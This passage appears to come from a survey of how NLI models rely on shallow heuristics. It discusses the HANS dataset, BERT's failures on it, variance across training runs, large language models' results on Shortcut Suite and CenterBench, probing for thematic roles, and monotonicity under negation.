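Every constituent of the premise is an unbroken stretch of it, and every such stretch contains only the premise's words, so the constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic, which is a special case of the lexical overlap heuristic. A model that always follows the lexical overlap heuristic will therefore fail on all three kinds of example, while one that follows only the constituent heuristic could still get the other two right. To make this difference visible, McCoy and colleagues kept the sets separate, so that no hypothesis in the lexical overlap set is an unbroken stretch of its premise and no hypothesis in the subsequence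 set is a constituent.

### Why MultiNLI encourages these rules

McCoy and colleagues counted the MultiNLI training pairs that support or contradict each heuristic. The lexical overlap counts include the subsequence counts, which include the constituent counts.

| Heuristic | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 |

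When every word of the hypothesis comes from the premise, "entailment" is the right answer 89% of the time. The exceptions are so rare that a model that gave this answer whenever the words overlapped completely would be wrong on less than 0.07% of MultiNLI's 392,702 training pairs. *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics* (2022) reports a similar count of about 250 exceptions.

Even these exceptions may not teach a model much about structure. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle these by learning that a missing "not" means contradiction, and keep the overlap rule for everything else. Few exceptions resemble "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency", where a model has to identify each noun's role.

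The 2005 RTE data have the opposite imbalance, because their annotators deliberately favoured non-entailments among pairs with overlapping words. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) suggests that MultiNLI's crowd workers reused the premise's words to save effort when writing a true sentence. If so, other datasets collected in the same way probably share MultiNLI's imbalance, as McCoy and colleagues also suspect.

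### Templates and controls

Each heuristic has ten templates, five for which it gives the right answer and five for which it gives the wrong one. One of the templates for the subsequence heuristic is

The N₁ P the N₂ V → The N₂ V

where N is a noun, P a preposition and V a verb. Filling it in gives "The lawyer by the actor ran" and the non-entailed "The actor ran". McCoy and colleagues generated 1,000 pairs from each of the 30 templates, for a total of 30,000, of which half are entailments.

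HANS also controls for other explanations of a model's answers, including plausibility. Its nouns make sensible subjects and objects for its verbs, so a judge can call a lawyer and a lawyer can call a judge. It has no pairs like "The student read the book" and "The book read the student", where the second sentence is false whatever the premise is.

A model could also fail because the grammar is unfamiliar. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model can only recognize this if it has learned that a whole clause can follow "believed". The test would be unfair if the model's training data only used "believed" with a noun as its object. McCoy and colleagues therefore chose verbs that occur at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training data in each construction that the test requires.

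### The first results

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI: Decomposable Attention, ESIM, SPINN and BERT. The first two also appear in the Glockner results, and of these two only ESIM processes the words in order. SPINN combines words into phrases by following a parse tree supplied with the sentence.

The last column below is the average over all of HANS, calculated from the separate scores.

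| Model | MultiNLI | Entailments, all three sets | Non-entailments: lexical overlap | Non-entailments: subsequence | Non-entailments: constituent | HANS overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72% | 97–100% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 50% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98–100% | 1% | 2% | 1% | 50% |
| SPINN | 67% | 93–96% | 2% | 6% | 11% | 51% |
| BERT | 84% | 95–99% | 16% | 4% | 16% | 55% |
| Always "entailment" | – | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

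The models answered "entailment" to almost everything, as they would if they had learned the heuristics. ESIM had access to word order but did no better than the model that ignores it. SPINN had the worst score on MultiNLI and the best on the subsequence set, perhaps because those hypotheses cut across the units in its parse tree.

The overall column shows why the two labels need separate scores. Since half the pairs are entailments, overall accuracy is

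A = (A_E + A_N) / 2

where A_E is accuracy on the entailments and A_N is accuracy on the non-entailments. A program that always answers "entailment" scores (100 + 0) / 2 = 50%, and so does one that tosses a coin, with (50 + 50) / 2. The coin has no preference for either answer, while the other program follows the overlap heuristic perfectly. An overall score of 50% can't tell them apart.

A bias towards "non-entailment" can be just as hard to see. Bedaride and Gardent's *Syntactic testsuites and Textual Entailment Recognition* reports that their own system, Afazio, had an apparently reasonable accuracy of 73.2% on a larger suite of 10,000 generated pairs. It correctly classified 97% of the non-entailments but only 49% of the entailments.

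The passive is the clearest case in HANS. BERT accepted all the valid inferences, such as from "The authors were supported by the tourists" to "The tourists supported the authors". But it also accepted all the invalid ones, such as from "The senators were helped by the managers" to "The senators helped the managers". Its perfect score on the valid passives came from accepting every passive pair, so the score isn't evidence that BERT had mastered the passive.

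In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) lists McCoy and colleagues' results among several surprising failures of widely used models, but warns against citing older models' failures as if they applied to newer ones. The models in the table date from 2019 or earlier. Large language models do considerably better on HANS, as the next section explains.

### Differences between constructions and between runs

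BERT's averages of 4% to 16% combine very different scores. It got 39% of the non-entailed conjunctions right but none of the subject–object swaps, which seem simpler.

BERT rejected 39% of the invalid conjunctions, but it also rejected 23% of the valid ones, such as "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors" with "The secretaries saw the actors". The difference is only 16 points, and some of its correct rejections came from a general reluctance to accept conjunctions. Its 50% on clauses after words like "if" and "unless" is better evidence that it can tell valid pairs from invalid ones, because it accepted all the valid pairs with words like "because".

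These figures come from a single training run. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the output layer. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI. The table shows their range on some of HANS's non-entailments, alongside the original result.

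| Premise | Non-entailed hypothesis | BERT, original run | BERT, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 0–66% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 25% | 4–76% |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 39% | 12–72% |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 0–4% |
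| The managers near the scientist shouted. | The scientist shouted. | 6% | 0–35% |
| The managers heard the secretary resigned. | The managers heard the secretary. | 2% | 0–5% |
| If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced. | The doctor resigned. | 50% | 14–70% |
| If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced. | The lawyer danced. | 0% | 0–3% |

The 0% on subject–object swaps was partly bad luck, since the average over the 100 runs was 19%. It is therefore too strong to say that BERT can't handle swaps. That average is still far below the 50% expected from random guessing, so most runs did lean heavily towards "entailment". The failure on passives is much more consistent, with no run above 4%, so the claim that BERT models of this size trained only on MultiNLI can't handle passives is well supported.

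### How well people do

The models' failures on HANS would be less striking if people also found it difficult. McCoy and colleagues collected judgments from Mechanical Turk workers and three linguists who had not heard of the project. The linguists averaged 97% and the crowd workers averaged 76%, even after the researchers excluded 105 of the 200 workers for getting at least one of ten easy control questions wrong. Workers from the same platform score about 92% on MultiNLI, so HANS is harder for them.

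Some of the sentences are hard because they mislead the reader at first. "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived" seems to be about actors presenting doctors until the reader reaches "arrived". McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which people read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", and some afterwards said that Jerry had played the violin. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), which tests a large language model on HANS, also notes that people find many of the hardest HANS cases confusing.

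Difficulty can't explain the models' pattern of errors, however. The crowd workers got 75% of the entailments and 77% of the non-entailments right, while BERT got about 97% and 12%. If the workers had relied on word overlap, they would have shown BERT's imbalance. These figures are averages over many constructions, and people may still fall back on overlap for misleading sentences like the one about Jerry. But few readers would have trouble with "The senators mentioned the artist", and the models failed on that too.

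### Disputed labels

Merging "neutral" and "contradiction" into "non-entailment" avoids the dispute over which of them fits a swapped sentence. But the models were trained with three labels, and how their answers were converted to two could have affected the scores.

McCoy and colleagues took each model's highest-scoring label and counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "non-entailment". They also tried adding the scores of those two labels, which made little difference because the models nearly always gave one label more than half the probability. When they merged the two labels in MultiNLI before training, BERT scored 4%, 2% and 20% on the three sets of non-entailments, compared with 16%, 4% and 16% without the merge. Converting three labels to two therefore does not explain the low scores, and the linguists' 97% suggests that few pairs have a wrong label.

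### Too few templates

HANS has thirty thousand pairs, but those from the same template differ only in their vocabulary. To see how this affects the scores, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, trained each of several models ten times and measured how much its accuracy varied. Adjusted for the size of the test sets, the accuracy of the six pretrained models varied between 7 and 18 times as much on HANS as on MultiNLI.

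They explain this by splitting the variance of a model's accuracy into two parts. If cᵢ is 1 when a training run gets example i right and 0 when it gets it wrong, and N is the number of examples, then

Var(A) = (1/N²) · (Σᵢ Var(cᵢ) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cov(cᵢ, cⱼ))

The first sum measures how much each answer varies on its own. The second is large when a run that gets one example right also tends to get others right. On MultiNLI, the answers vary mostly independently, so the differences between runs cancel out. On HANS, groups of answers change together, so the second sum is much larger than the first.

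The subject–object swaps show how strong this effect is. Over the 100 runs of McCoy, Min and Linzen, accuracy on the 1,000 swaps averaged 19%, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. If the answers had varied independently, the standard deviation would have been at most √(0.19 × 0.81 / 1,000), or 1.2 points. About five independent examples would produce a spread of 17 points. The 1,000 pairs measure a single trained model precisely, but they are little help in predicting how the next one will behave. More training runs would improve that prediction more than additional pairs would. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting both parts of the variance and building test sets with more varied language.

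Evidence suggests that the failure isn't specific to the small number of templates in HANS. McCoy and colleagues tested BERT on the comparatives from Dasgupta and colleagues, which use a different vocabulary and a construction that HANS lacks. BERT labeled all the entailments correctly, but only 28% of the short non-entailments and 26% of the long ones.

The other evidence comes from MultiNLI itself. In one pair, a man called Ca'daan leaves his horse Whitebelly behind and borrows another, Gray Cloud, from his uncle. The hypothesis swaps the horses' names. A crowd worker wrote this pair without a template, and all 100 BERT models got it wrong. This is only one example, but the overlap heuristic predicts this kind of mistake.

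### Structure that depends on particular words

Parts of HANS test word meaning as well as structure. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that all ten templates for the constituent heuristic depend on what particular words imply. For example, "The lawyer knew that the judges shouted" entails "The judges shouted" because of the word "knew".

Six of the ten templates depend on function words such as "if", "because", "and" and "or", which count as part of the structure in the substitution test. The other four depend on content words, either verbs such as "know" and "say" or adverbs such as "certainly" and "probably", so their entailments are lexical. One of the subsequence templates is also lexical, because the step from "The author read the book" to "The author read" fails when "read" is replaced with "broke".

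Removing these templates would not change the main result. BERT averages 16% on the constituent non-entailments with the verb and adverb templates and 17% without them. The passives and swaps, on which BERT originally scored 0%, don't depend on any such word. But a model's score on the constituent set is weaker evidence of how well it handles structure than its score on the lexical overlap set, where the order of the nouns usually determines the answer.

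### Testing structure with new names

HANS requires a model to apply what it learned from MultiNLI, while the dataset by Salvatore and colleagues tests whether a model can learn a structural pattern from examples and apply it to names it has not seen.

They began by checking how far ordinary benchmarks depend on structure. They reduced SNLI and MultiNLI to two equally common labels, "contradiction" and "non-contradiction", and trained a simple bag-of-words classifier, which has no information about word order, on each. It scored 63.9% on SNLI and 61.9% on MultiNLI, where guessing would score 50%. A classifier would get the same scores if it labeled about 28% of the SNLI pairs and 24% of the MultiNLI pairs correctly and guessed the rest. Better knowledge of words might settle many of the remaining pairs too, so they don't necessarily require structure.

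Salvatore and colleagues wrote templates in a small formal language with people, places and relations such as "x has visited y" and "x is taller than y". A program turned these into English and Portuguese sentences. Each task has 10,000 training pairs and 1,000 test pairs, with equal numbers of contradictions and non-contradictions. In English, the training pairs use men's names and countries, while the test pairs use women's names and American cities, so a model can't succeed by memorizing facts about particular names.

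The table shows accuracy on the English version. The GRU, which reads a sentence one word at a time, had the highest average of the three recurrent models tested.

| Task | A premise and a contradiction of it | Bag of words | GRU | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Joe has visited Japan. / Joe didn't visit Japan. | 52.1% | 50.6% | 99.8% |
| Coordination | Felix and Tyler have visited Bolivia. / Tyler didn't visit Bolivia. | 50.7% | 50.2% | 100% |
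| Quantifiers | Everyone has visited every place. / Timothy didn't visit El Salvador. | 63.5% | 66.1% | 90.5% |
| Definite description | Carlos is the person that has visited every place. / Carlos did not visit Germany. | 51.0% | 52.7% | 100% |
| Comparatives | Francis is taller than Joe, Joe is taller than Ryan. / Ryan is taller than Francis. | 50.6% | 50.2% | 100% |
| Counting | Philip has visited only two people. / Philip has visited John, Carla and Bruce. | 55.5% | 82.7% | 87.5% |
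| All of these mixed | – | 54.1% | 53.7% | 94.6% |

BERT averaged 96.1% accuracy, compared with 58.0% for the GRU and 53.9% for the bag of words. It did worst on counting, where the answer depends on what each number means as well as on the pattern. Its accuracy fell to chance when Salvatore and colleagues removed either the premise or the hypothesis, or assigned the training labels at random.

Every model was more accurate when the training and test pairs used the same names, by an average of 17.6 points for the bag-of-words model, 9.6 for the GRU and 5.3 for BERT. The bag-of-words model evidently exploited particular names, which using separate names for training and testing was meant to prevent.

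Some of the tasks may still allow a shortcut. In the negation example, the non-contradictory hypothesis is "Lana didn't visit France", and the premise mentions neither Lana nor France. A model could solve such pairs by checking whether the names in the hypothesis occur in the premise. The bag-of-words classifier can't reveal this shortcut because it can't match names it has never seen. Some tasks may also require little knowledge of grammar. A version of BERT pretrained only on Chinese learned to solve the Portuguese negation, coordination and definite description tasks, although it split Portuguese words into meaningless fragments. Salvatore and colleagues suggest that it learned a simple pattern among the repeated fragments.

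The comparatives are a stricter test, because "Francis is taller than Ryan" and "Ryan is taller than Francis" contain the same words and only one is consistent with the premise. BERT got all of them right, but it had trained on 10,000 pairs of that kind. The BERT that failed on the swaps in HANS had trained on MultiNLI, where pairs like that are very rare. The two results are therefore compatible. BERT could learn to use the order of two names when its training examples required it, and training on MultiNLI usually didn't lead it to do so. (Adding HANS-like examples to MultiNLI also raises scores sharply, and a later section discusses what that implies.)

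## How large language models handle changes of structure

BERT learned from MultiNLI to accept almost any hypothesis made of the premise's own words. The best prompted models reject the swaps and reversed passives that BERT accepted, though they still make mistakes on some other constructions.

### Shortcut Suite

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested language models on Shortcut Suite, a collection of test sets that each target one shortcut, in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* Three of the sets, one for each HANS heuristic, contain 3,000 HANS pairs each, half of them entailments. The table shows results for prompts without examples. The columns for these three sets give accuracy on entailments first, then on non-entailments.

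| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.7 / 100 | 95.8 / 73.5 | 96.7 / 80.0 | 85.6% |
| Gemini-Pro | 81.3 / 97.7 | 88.6 / 48.6 | 77.9 / 47.2 | 76.2% |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 94.3 / 96.8 | 99.7 / 39.9 | 83.9 / 11.1 | 74.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.5 / 83.8 | 58.6 / 58.3 | 67.5 / 40.2 | 56.7% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 99.0 / 42.2 | 99.7 / 6.0 | 95.9 / 0.8 | 54.3% |
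| Mistral-7B | 53.9 / 96.2 | 57.9 / 73.9 | 48.8 / 75.9 | 49.4% |

GPT-4 rejected every non-entailment in the lexical overlap set, which includes the subject–object swaps and reversed passives. It also accepted 96.7% of the entailments, so it wasn't just avoiding the answer "entailment". BERT originally rejected 16% of these non-entailments, and a fine-tuned BERT in *UNMASK* (2026) rejected 9.5%.

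The other two sets were harder, even for GPT-4. LLaMA-2-13B scored much like BERT on the non-entailments, so a model can follow the heuristics without fine-tuning on MultiNLI.

It is easier to compare the models with a single number that does not depend on how readily they answer "entailment". With A_E and A_N again standing for accuracy on the entailments and the non-entailments, a model wrongly accepts 100 − A_N per cent of the non-entailments. The gap between its correct and incorrect acceptances is

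D = A_E − (100 − A_N) = A_E + A_N − 100

A perfect model has a D of 100, and one that ignores the sentences has a D of about 0, whichever label it prefers. On the constituent set, Mistral-7B rejected nearly as many non-entailments as GPT-4, but it also rejected half the entailments, so its D is only 25, compared with GPT-4's 77. The prompt that Yuan and colleagues print offers three labels, two of which count as non-entailment, so a model choosing labels at random would reject 67% of all pairs.

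LLaMA-3-70B has a D of 91 on the lexical overlap set but −5 on the constituent set. The model may have trouble with the words that decide the answers in the constituent set, such as "unless" or "knew", even if it parses the sentences correctly.

### Examples in the prompt

Yuan and colleagues also tried adding solved examples to the prompt. Three MultiNLI examples raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on MultiNLI from 56.7% to 61.7% but made it accept many more of the invalid HANS pairs:

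| Examples in GPT-3.5's prompt | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5 / 83.8 | 58.6 / 58.3 | 67.5 / 40.2 |
| From MultiNLI | 93.3 / 38.7 | 91.3 / 23.3 | 96.7 / 9.3 |
| From HANS | 86.3 / 90.3 | 81.7 / 56.3 | 82.3 / 35.0 |

Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model picked up biases from the MultiNLI examples. On the subsequence and constituent sets, D fell by only about two points, so most of the change is that the model became more likely to answer "entailment". On the lexical overlap set, D fell from 53 to 32, so the model also got worse at telling valid pairs from invalid ones.

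With HANS examples, D rose to 77, 38 and 17 on the three sets. When both labels are counted, GPT-3.5 did better with these examples than with none on all three sets. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the examples were still worse than none, but this is true only of the non-entailments in two sets, by 2 and 5 points. Some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the templates, which the examples and the test pairs share.

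The MultiNLI examples affected other models differently. GPT-4's non-entailment scores barely changed on two sets and rose from 80% to 92% on the constituent set. ChatGLM3-6B, a small open model, labeled every HANS pair "entailment".

### Reasoning step by step

A prompt can also ask a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Yuan and colleagues report that this "chain-of-thought" prompting notably reduces reliance on shortcuts. For example, LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy on the constituent non-entailments rose from 0.8% to 41.7%. But its accuracy on the entailments in that set fell from 95.9% to 53.9%, so it had become less willing to answer "entailment" without getting better at the task. Here is D for four models, without and with written reasoning:

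| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97 → 94 | 69 → 59 | 77 → 90 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 91 → 78 | 40 → 52 | −5 → 20 |
| Mistral-7B | 50 → 71 | 32 → 47 | 25 → 30 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 41 → 34 | 6 → 9 | −3 → −4 |

Reasoning clearly helped Mistral-7B, and it helped GPT-4 on the constituent set. On the subsequence set, GPT-4 did worse with it.

One printed answer shows how written reasoning can fail. The premise is "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers", and the hypothesis is that the professor recommended them. Gemini-Pro's answer has four steps:

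1. It repeats the premise correctly.
2. It describes the hypothesis as restating "the same idea", that the professor recommended the bankers.
3. It calls the two sentences "syntactically identical" and concludes that they have the same meaning.
4. It answers "entailment".

The mistake is in step 2. "Near the professor" describes the manager, so the manager did the recommending. No step identifies the subject of "recommended", and the later steps build on the misreading.

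In another printed answer, the model takes the premise "The doctors that believed the managers introduced the bankers" to mean that the doctors believed that the managers introduced the bankers, as if "that" came after "believed". In a third, the model infers "The judge knew the lawyer" from "The judge knew the lawyer thanked the actor". This error is more understandable, because a judge who knows this about a lawyer may well know the lawyer too, and some definitions of entailment accept likely conclusions.

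Yuan and colleagues also used an NLI classifier to look for contradictions within each explanation. By this measure, only 11.3% of GPT-4's explanations for the lexical overlap non-entailments were consistent, although all its answers were right. The low figure may be due to the measure, because an explanation that correctly restates a premise and a hypothesis that contradicts it will contain two contradictory statements.

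### Scores of later models

Developers rarely publish NLI scores for large language models. *Lost in Inference* notes that GPT-3 was the only major model released with such scores. Scores on HANS therefore come from separate studies, which tend to use older or smaller models.

*When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) reports 82% accuracy for GPT-4o on all of HANS. GPT-4's six scores in Shortcut Suite average 90%, but this doesn't mean that GPT-4o is worse, because the two studies used different prompts and selections of pairs.

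Some small models still perform at chance. Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with a billion parameters, scored 52.3% in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026). *Lost in Inference* reports that a model with eight billion parameters, trained from scratch for the study, still did no better than chance on HANS after two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It also reports that Llama 3.1 and Mistral models did poorly without examples and much better with one. These models had only been through pretraining, so they may have needed an example to learn how to answer, which could explain why their results seem to conflict with GPT-3.5's.

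Fine-tuning can produce BERT's pattern in newer models too. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,000 MultiNLI pairs. Both models then scored 92–93% on MultiNLI and over 99% on HANS's entailments, but only 39.2% and 45.1% on its non-entailments. Their D values were 39 and 44. Yuan and colleagues prompted the similar LLaMA-3-8B without fine-tuning it, and its average D was 43. Fine-tuning may therefore have made the models more likely to answer "entailment" without making them worse at telling entailments from non-entailments.

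The best models of 2025 make almost no mistakes on syllogisms, another kind of structural inference. An example is "All violinists are musicians, and no musicians are judges, so no violinists are judges". *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested whether 14 models could tell if such arguments were valid. Six scored above 95%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 99.6%. The small Llama 3.2 models did much worse, and their answers matched the believability of the conclusion more often than the validity of the argument. This resembles the attestation bias that McKenna and colleagues found with verbs.

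### Whether models have seen the test

HANS has been public since 2019, so a model might do well because it saw the test pairs in training. *Lost in Inference* checked for this in the training data of two models its researchers had built. For each test item, they calculated the share of its tokens that belong to a run of eight tokens also found in the training data. They compared accuracy on the whole test with accuracy on the items with little or no overlap. For HANS, they found almost no overlapping items and no sign of inflated scores.

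This result applies only to those two models, since GPT-4 and Gemini had different training data. The method is also weak for sentences as short as those in HANS. "The senators mentioned the artist" has five words, so a run of eight tokens would have to continue into the hypothesis. If a web page stored the two sentences in a different format, the check could miss them.

A model could also learn the patterns without seeing any of the test pairs, because many papers describe HANS and print examples from it. Since the test uses only 30 templates, knowing a few of them could noticeably raise a score. GPT-4 probably hadn't memorized the whole test, because it missed 26.5% of the subsequence non-entailments. But its perfect score on the lexical overlap non-entailments could still come from familiarity with those templates, and testing for that requires new sentences.

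### Newly written sentences

For *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) wrote 360 sentences with one clause inside another, such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed". Half describe plausible events. The other half have the same structure, but each participant does what another would normally do, as in "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail". This sentence entails that the waiter delivered mail, but a model that relied on what usually happens would choose the mailman.

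The dataset, CenterBench, has 9,720 questions about these sentences, which have one to six embedded clauses. Even two make a sentence hard to follow, as in "The bicycle that the car that the truck hit bumped fell over." Some questions ask who did what, such as "Who seated the waiter?", while others ask how many participants there are or what led to an event.

Madhusudan and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning. Accuracy fell from about 80% with one embedded clause to between 24% and 52% with six. Plausibility made little difference to average accuracy with one or two clauses. From three clauses onwards, the models did better on plausible sentences, and the average gap grew to over nine percentage points at six clauses. This suggests that the models relied more on plausibility as the structure became harder to follow.

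The 80% reflects more than syntax, because the questions about causes have debatable answers. For example, the correct answer to the question of what led the mailman to startle a dog is "no prior events". Plausibility also had the opposite effect on questions about resulting actions, where models did better with implausible sentences.

Versions of these models that reason at length before answering were more accurate. In their written reasoning, they still sometimes chose a plausible reading over the grammatical one or refused to report an implausible event. In a pilot with 24 people, plausibility helped at some depths and hurt at others, but each person saw only one sentence, so the pilot can't establish how people would compare with the models.

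### Supplying the structure as a graph

If a model has trouble working out the structure of a sentence, providing that structure might help. Min and colleagues tried this with Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), which represents a sentence as a graph of concepts and their roles. In the graph for "The judge advised the scientist", a node for advising is linked to the judge as the adviser and to the scientist as the person advised. Swapping the two nouns swaps their roles in the graph.

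An automatic parser produced graphs for MultiNLI and HANS. GPT-4o then answered "Yes" or "No" to whether each hypothesis followed:

| Input | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 91% | 82% |
| Sentences and graphs | 75% | 87% |
| Graphs alone | 68% | 70% |

Adding graphs to the sentences made GPT-4o answer "No" more often, by 1,759 answers on HANS and 2,274 on MultiNLI. "No" is correct for non-entailments and wrong for entailments. On HANS, accuracy rose by 5 points on 30,000 pairs, a net gain of about 1,500 correct answers, so about 1,630 of the extra "No" answers were correct and about 130 were wrong. On MultiNLI, which has about 10,000 pairs, the number of correct answers fell by about 1,600, so about 340 of the extra "No" answers were correct and about 1,940 were wrong.

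The extra "No" answers were therefore mostly right on HANS and mostly wrong on MultiNLI. Min and colleagues explain that the graphs exaggerate small differences between sentences. In HANS, the two sentences share their words, so a difference between their graphs often reflects a change of roles. In MultiNLI, the graphs also differ when people express the same thing in different words. One premise mentions shopping malls "where everything you're looking for is available", and its hypothesis is "Everything can be found inside a shopping mall". The hypothesis follows from the premise, but their graphs scored only 27.7 out of 100 on a measure of overlap.

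Min and colleagues conclude that the improvement on HANS did not come from deeper understanding. But GPT-4o did use the graphs selectively there, since a random shift towards "No" would have made it get many more of the entailments wrong.

A version of BERT trained on MultiNLI with only graphs as input scored 74% on MultiNLI but 51% on HANS, where it answered "entailment" 98.3% of the time. This may be because it compared the concepts in the graphs and ignored the links between them. The graphs for "The judge and the president advised the scientist" and "The scientist advised the judge" share many concepts, just as the sentences share many words.

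Versions that received both graphs and text had the opposite bias, answering "non-entailment" to about 87% of HANS pairs. They even failed to recognize that "Clearly the bankers waited" entails "The bankers waited". Training on MultiNLI evidently did little to make BERT use the role information, even when it was explicit in the input.

### Who did what to whom inside the models

Most models have to work out the roles from the sentence alone. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, examined whether models represent these roles internally. They used BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B, with no training beyond predicting words. They started with 94 sentences in which either participant could plausibly perform the action, such as "The lawyer saved the author", and wrote four variations of each:

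| Variation | Words | Roles |
|---|---|---|
| The attorney rescued the writer. | Near-synonyms | Same |
| The author was saved by the lawyer. | Same | Same |
| The author saved the lawyer. | Same | Reversed |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer. | Near-synonyms | Reversed |

Denning and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare each model's vector for the original sentence with its vector for each variation. In all four models, the swapped sentence was closer to the original than the passive was, although the passive has the same meaning.

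People who rated the same pairs for similarity showed the opposite pattern. They rated the passive about as similar to the original as the version with near-synonyms and the same structure, and the swap about as dissimilar as the last variation, which changes the words, the structure and the roles. A program that judged entailment by the similarity of the models' vectors would accept the swap, "The author saved the lawyer", before the valid passive.

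Information about roles could still be present in a small part of the vector. To look for it, Denning and colleagues wrote 1,200 sentences about giving in 12 structures, from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who the milk was given to by the man". They trained a simple classifier to decide from the vectors of two sentences whether the sentences had the same giver and recipient. They trained it on ten structures at a time and tested it on the other two, so learning what "by" means in one kind of passive would not be enough.

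Accuracy was mostly below 60%, while guessing would score 50%. GPT-2's best layer did slightly better, but its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on the structures tested. For comparison, about 70% of the people who rated such sentences gave higher ratings to pairs with matching roles.

Denning and colleagues found much clearer evidence in BERT's attention heads, which determine how much the vector for each word draws on the other words. The same kind of classifier reached 79% when it used the weights from the best head. In most of the structures, the verb in that head gave more weight to the giver than to the recipient. The researchers tested only BERT's heads because the method needs a model in which words can draw on later words as well as earlier ones.

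### How correct answers and weak representations can coexist

GPT-4's success on swaps doesn't contradict these findings. One reason is that similarity measures what dominates a vector, which can hide information that is there. Suppose that a sentence's vector has just three numbers, for its words, its construction and its agent (the one who acts):

- "The lawyer saved the author": (4, 3, 1)
- "The author saved the lawyer": (4, 3, −1)
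- "The author was saved by the lawyer": (4, −3, 1)

The original has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the swap and only 0.31 with the passive. But a later part of the model could identify the agent every time from the third number alone.

The classifier in the second experiment might have found such a number, but it was linear and used the difference between two vectors, so it could only add up weighted numbers and apply a cut-off. If a number is 1 when the man gives and −1 when the woman does, the difference is 0 for matching roles and either 2 or −2 for reversed roles. No single cut-off separates 0 from both 2 and −2, so the classifier could use this number only if the sentences always came in the same order. Denning and colleagues acknowledge that their method could miss information stored in a nonlinear form. The method also relied mainly on a single vector for each sentence, while a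 model answering a question can draw on the vectors of all the earlier words.

GPT-4 is also far more capable than the models Denning and colleagues examined, and it was trained further on human feedback. The researchers avoided prompting because a model could answer wrongly because it misunderstood the question, or correctly by using a shortcut. Their results therefore concern what models learn to represent from word prediction, and don't establish how accurately these models would answer questions about roles. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) likewise reports that the syntactic information researchers can detect inside models doesn't explain how well those models do on tests of syntax.

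Changing a component and observing the effect is a more direct way to find out whether a model uses it. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* changed attention heads in Gemma 3 1B that help to link a displaced phrase to its verb, such as "the cat" to "chased" in "the cat that the dog chased". Multiplying their activations by 1.5 raised accuracy on HANS from 52.3% to 54.9%, and multiplying them by 0.8 lowered it to 51.6%. These results suggest that the heads contribute to the answers, but the differences are small. Without separate scores for entailments and non-entailments, the differences could also reflect a shift towards one label.

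## When negation reverses a word-level entailment

"The judge paid a violinist" entails "The judge paid a musician". Adding "not" to both sentences reverses the entailment. "The judge did not pay a musician" entails "The judge did not pay a violinist", but a judge who did not pay a violinist may still have paid a drummer. To label all these pairs correctly, a model has to use both the fact that a violinist is a musician and the rule that "not" reverses the direction.

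These entailments are lexical by the substitution test, but the structure of the sentence decides which way they run.

### Upward and downward contexts

Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences for Neural NLI*, treat the rest of the sentence as a function f that turns a word or phrase into a sentence. If f is "The judge paid a ___", then f(violinist) is "The judge paid a violinist". Let X ⊑ Y mean that every X is a Y, and let ⇒ stand for entailment between sentences. Then:

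- f is upward monotone if X ⊑ Y implies f(X) ⇒ f(Y).
- f is downward monotone if X ⊑ Y implies f(Y) ⇒ f(X).

"The judge paid a ___" is upward monotone, and "The judge did not pay a ___" is downward monotone. Some contexts, such as "Exactly one ___ slept", are neither. If exactly one violinist slept, other musicians may have slept too, and if exactly one musician slept, that musician may have been a drummer.

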